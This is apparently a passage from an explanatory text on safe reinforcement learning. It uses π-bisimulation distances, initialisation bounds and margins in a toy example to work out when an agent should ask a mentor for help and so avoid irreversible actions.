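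The agent can re-evaluate the distance before each policy change. It should choose the new policy, compute the distance for that policy, and only then decide whether to act in t. Kemertas and Jepson started their distances at zero, which makes unfinished estimates too small. If every pair of distinct states starts at 10 instead, applying the defining equation repeatedly lowers the π-bisimulation distances towards their true values, and never below them. Stopping early may then lead the agent to ask for help unnecessarily, but not to skip asking because it underestimated a distance. After 44 rounds of this calculation, no distance is more than 0.1 too large. If the agent has no record of an action, it can assume the outcome that makes the distance largest.

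If recomputing is too slow, the agent can add the earlier margin of 200τ to its stored distance of 0. With a threshold of 1, it can act alone while τ is at most 0.005. This limits the loss in average reward, since taking b in t with probability 0.005 lowers the expected reward only from 5 to 4.975. But over 1,000 separate runs that each reach a state like t, there is a 99% chance that the agent takes b at least once and is trapped. A margin therefore works better for mistakes the agent can recover from than for permanent ones.

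To avoid permanent mistakes, the agent can check the action it is about to take. It draws an action from its policy, then compares that action in t with the same action in known states, using the state-action distance for the policy it will follow afterwards. It asks for help if no known pair is close enough, or if it has no record of that action in t. If the agent draws a in t and has a record of it, it acts alone and earns 5. If it draws b, it asks for help and a competent mentor answers a, so it also earns 5.

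Cohen and Hutter describe an even stricter rule, under which the agent takes only actions it has seen the mentor take in the same state. They suggest this may be enough for a weak agent in a simple environment. Both rules lead to some unnecessary questions, but an agent that sticks to the mentor's answers asks at most once per state.

With camera images, the agent almost never sees the same state twice, so it would keep asking for help indefinitely. To become self-sufficient, it has to accept some untried actions because the new state resembles a known one. This requires an assumption such as local generalization, and a distance that the agent can compute before anyone has tried the action. The agent can compute the π-bisimulation distance for its current policy beforehand, but under that policy the distance between s and t is 0.
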